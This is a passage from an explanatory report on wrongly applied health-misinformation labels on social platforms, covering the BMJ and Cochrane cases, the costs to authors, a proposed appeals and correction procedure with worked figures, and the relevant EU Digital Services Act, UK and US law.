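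The journal also had nobody who could settle the whole complaint. Lead Stories' editor, Alan Duke, told *The BMJ* that Facebook's messages could sound "overly aggressive and scary" but that only Facebook could change them (New Statesman). After about two months of appeals, *The BMJ* reported that it had made no progress and that Facebook was still obscuring the article (SciTechDaily).

Professional fact-checkers made the central judgement in this case, so human review does not guarantee that a label will be undisputed. The case is weaker evidence about review by medical experts, because a specialist in clinical trials might have written the more precise label, or might have been just as worried about how activists were using the article. The journal's editors had the most medical expertise of those involved, but they had no power over the label.

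### An error nobody explained

In the same week that Lead Stories published its fact-check, Instagram restricted the account of Cochrane, an international organisation whose systematic reviews inform medical guidelines. For a few weeks nobody could tag or mention it. UnHerd reported that users who tried saw a warning that Cochrane had "repeatedly posted content that goes against our community guidelines" on COVID-19 or vaccines. Instagram had restricted an account rather than labelled a post, but its warning amounted to accusing Cochrane of spreading falsehoods, much as a label would.

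Cochrane guessed that its July 2021 review of ivermectin was the trigger. According to the American Council on Science and Health's *COVID Misinformation Blunder*, the review had found the evidence too weak to support using the drug for COVID-19 outside well-designed trials. If the guess is right, Instagram punished Cochrane for contradicting the misinformation. Instagram also removed a post about the review, and Twitter put a misleading-content tag on a post about Cochrane winning an award for trustworthy information.

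Nobody has publicly explained whether software, a reviewer or a series of user reports caused the restriction. Without an explanation, Cochrane could not know what to avoid in future, and outsiders cannot tell which part of the system needed fixing.

| Case | Probable source of the error | Who could have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter, "oxygen" posts | Keyword rule | Anyone reading a sample of labels |
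| TikTok, COVID-19 videos | Hashtag rule | Anyone, for unrelated videos; someone with medical knowledge for the rest |
| Meta, Kyiv monastery | Copying a fact-check to the wrong posts | Anyone comparing the posts with the fact-check |
| Facebook, *The BMJ* | Fact-checkers' judgement and Facebook's wording | Possibly a specialist in clinical trials, with power over the wording |
| Instagram, Cochrane | Not disclosed | Probably a medical expert reading the posts first |

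Catching some of the clearest errors did not require medical training. A platform that hired doctors only to approve verdicts would have missed the Kyiv error, and one that used only general moderators might have made the Cochrane error again. But these five cases are not a random sample, because journals and news organisations can publicise their complaints, while a patient whose post is wrongly labelled usually cannot.

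### What a wrong label costs the author

The largest loss is often an audience that the platform cannot give back. Suppose a paediatrician's post would normally get 100,000 views, and the platform wrongly labels it and reduces its later views by 80%. If the post would have received 60,000 of its views while the appeal was pending, then:

lost views = 60,000 × 0.8 = 48,000

If the platform decided the appeal within a few hours, when only 20,000 of those views were at stake, the post would lose 16,000 views. Restoring the post's ranking after a week makes little difference to either figure, because most people have moved on to newer posts by then.

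Authors can also lose income, as some did in the Kyiv case, and a professional's reputation may suffer more than an anonymous user's. A patient searching a doctor's name could find a screenshot of the label long after the platform has removed it. Appeals also take time, which a journal can spare more easily than a nurse who posts in the evenings. Some authors will stop posting about health as a result.

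A wrong label and a missed post do similar damage to a reader's beliefs, so these losses are the main reason to treat a wrong label as worse. The argument is strongest when the platform also cuts reach or income, and a platform can weaken it considerably by not tying those penalties to automatic labels.

### A procedure for repairs

Labels are likely to matter more as platforms remove less content. *Meta's Shifting Response to AI-Generated Misinformation* (Čejková, 2026) examines a case of AI-fabricated health disinformation on Facebook in Czechia and describes how Meta's rules have shifted from removing content towards labelling it. A platform making that change must be able to correct labels at the same scale as it publishes them.

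Correcting a wrong label begins with a notice to the post's author. The notice should state the claim the platform thinks the post makes, the evidence against that claim, whether software or a person made the decision, and whether the platform has reduced the post's reach. For the beetroot post, it might read: "Software matched your post to the claim that beetroot juice can replace blood pressure tablets. A doctor reviewed that claim on 3 November. We have not reduced your post's reach. If you meant something else, tell us here." An author who was joking, or whose father's doctor had stopped the tablets, would know what to reply. The Council of Europe, an intergovernmental human rights organisation, has argued that platforms should be forbidden to demote posts secretly, because users cannot defend themselves against a restriction they don't know about.

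The author's objection determines who should hear the appeal:

| The author's objection | Who should decide | What to correct if the author is right |
|---|---|---|
| "I never claimed that" | Any trained reviewer | The match, and other posts matched in the same way |
| "What I claimed is true" | A medical expert who did not approve the original verdict | The verdict, and the label on every copy |
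| "The label is unfair to what I wrote" | An editor with power to change the wording | The wording, wherever it appears |

*The BMJ*'s complaint fell mostly under the last row of the table, where Lead Stories controlled the rating and Facebook controlled the wording. One person should be able to change both the rating and the wording. The platform should also hear appeals about fast-growing posts first, and suspend any limit on a post's reach if it misses the deadline for deciding the appeal.

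Correcting one post is not enough if software has copied the label to others. In the earlier example, each common claim appeared in an average of 60 posts a day, and 2% of authors appealed. If authors decide independently whether to appeal, the chance that at least one of the 60 does so is:

1 − 0.98^60 ≈ 70%

For a claim that appears in only one post, the chance is 2%. Appeals are therefore quite good at exposing wrong verdicts that software has copied many times, if one successful appeal leads to a check of all the copies. To run that check, the platform has to store with each label the verdict it came from and the version of the software that made the match. It can then withdraw every affected label at once and restore lost reach, payments and account standing without waiting for the other authors to complain.

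People who saw the wrong label also need to know that it was wrong. In April 2020, Facebook announced messages for users who had liked, commented on or reacted to harmful COVID-19 misinformation that it later removed. A platform could send a similar message after a wrong label: "We labelled a post about stroke symptoms as false. The advice was correct. If you notice these symptoms, call an ambulance." Messages about trivial errors would soon annoy people, so medical experts should choose which mistakes justify a message. For other mistakes, the platform could replace the label with a correction, which would reach anyone who returned to the post. Platforms should test the wording, since a message that repeats the mistaken label could reinforce it.

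Finally, the platform should publish how many labels it got wrong, and the obvious way of counting them is badly misleading. In the earlier system with a precision of 27%, 49,000 of the 67,000 labels each day are wrong. If 2% of those authors appeal and all of them win:

successful appeals = 49,000 × 0.02 = 980

980 ÷ 67,000 ≈ 1.5%

A platform could truthfully report reversing only 1.5% of its labels even if 73% of them were wrong. The share of appeals that succeed is a better warning sign. The platform should also publish the error rate from its random samples. For the wrong labels it withdrew, it should report how many there were, how many people saw them, how long they stayed up and what caused the errors. It should break all of this down by language and medical topic.

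### What EU law requires

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) makes parts of this procedure compulsory in the European Union, and most of its protections apply after a label appears. It does not require platforms to label false health claims, or to have a doctor or anyone else approve a label beforehand.

Article 17 requires a platform to give an affected user "a clear and specific statement of reasons" when it restricts a post. The statement must set out the facts behind the decision, any use of automation and how to challenge the result. The duty applies only if the platform imposed one of the listed restrictions because it considers the post illegal or incompatible with its terms.

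The listed restrictions include suspending payments or an account, and "any restrictions of the visibility of specific items of information" (Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*). The article's examples of restricted visibility are removal, disabled access and demotion, but not labels. The Act's explanatory introduction adds hidden restrictions that limit who can see a post (Prighter's *Recital 55*). A label leaves a post where it was, so on a plain reading it does not restrict visibility.

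The European Commission seems to take a broader view. Platforms must send their statements of reasons to a public database. The Commission's technical guide to the database, *API and Schema*, lists "Labelled content" as a type of visibility restriction, alongside removal and demotion. The guide shows that the Commission expects platforms to report some labels, but it is not legislation and a court could disagree.

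The second condition may also exclude some labels. If a platform's terms allow a false but lawful health claim, the platform can argue that a label only adds information and does not enforce a rule. This argument suits Community Notes especially well, because users write them about posts whether or not the posts break any rule.

Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain, free of charge, about the same kinds of restriction. Platforms must decide these complaints under the supervision of "appropriately qualified staff" and "not solely on the basis of automated means". This is the Act's clearest requirement for human judgement, but the Act doesn't define the qualifications. A moderator trained in the platform's rules might meet the requirement, even for a dispute about drug interactions. Users who are still dissatisfied can go to a certified independent body under Article 21, though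 its decisions do not bind the platform.

Article 15 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms to report on their moderation at least once a year, including indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated tools. Article 42 requires the largest platforms to report twice a year and break these figures down by official EU language. The Act's definition of content moderation includes detecting posts that break a platform's terms, as well as restricting their visibility, so the reporting duty probably covers software that searches for forbidden health claims and labels them.

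| Duty | Label alone | Label with reduced reach or payments, for breaking the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of reasons (Article 17) | Uncertain | Yes |
| Complaint not decided by automation alone (Article 20) | Uncertain | Yes |
| Reported error rate of automated tools (Article 15) | Probably, if the software enforces the platform's terms | Yes |

The Act does not prescribe one method for calculating the error rate in Article 15, so two platforms' figures may not be comparable. One platform could base its figure on a random sample and the other on successful appeals. A regulator or researcher should ask how a platform obtained its figure before relying on it.

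Platforms record in the database whether software found the post and whether software made the decision in full or in part. This helps separate machine errors from human ones, but the platforms enter the information themselves. *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023), an audit of these records, therefore treats them as self-reported. A platform that does not know a label is wrong will report it in the same way as a correct one.

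Under Recital 55, platforms need not give reasons for restricting deceptive, high-volume commercial content spread through bots or fake accounts. This exception might cover networks of fake doctors selling supplements, so a platform could act against them without explaining its decision to every account.

The right to complain is of little use to users whose posts the software has misread if they cannot explain the mistake. In October 2025 the Commission reached the preliminary view that Facebook's and Instagram's appeal systems did not let users give explanations or supporting evidence. The Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the Act.

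The Act covers services offered to users in the EU, so Shknieieva in Sydney probably had no rights under it when Facebook labelled the post about Kyiv. An author in Warsaw whose post reached fewer people because of the same error could have demanded reasons and a human decision.

### The United Kingdom and the United States

Neither country has a general equivalent of these duties. The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 deals mainly with illegal content and content harmful to children. It does not require platforms to correct lawful health misinformation seen by adults. Users can complain if a platform removes or restricts a post as illegal, but disputes over health labels rarely involve such decisions.

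The British Act is more specific about labels on journalism. Services that Ofcom, the regulator, places in its top category must generally notify a recognised news publisher and consider its response before taking action against its content, such as adding a warning label. This duty could help a publication in *The BMJ*'s position if it qualifies as a news publisher, but it doesn't cover a doctor posting from a personal account.

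In the United States, the First Amendment protects a platform's own speech and many of its decisions about what to show. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court indicated that this protection extends to moderating a feed, which includes attaching labels. Texas and Florida had passed laws requiring large platforms to explain some moderation decisions to users. The court sent the challenges to both laws back to lower courts without deciding whether those requirements are constitutional.

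American authors can sue for defamation if a label contains a false statement of fact that damages their reputation. Section 230, the law that shields platforms from liability for what users post, gives less protection for words the platform wrote itself. But courts often treat fact-checks as opinion or find them substantially true. The commentator Candace Owens sued Lead Stories over a fact-check of a COVID-19 post, and Delaware's Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of her case in 2022. For most American authors, the platform's appeal process is therefore the only practical way to get a wrong label removed.
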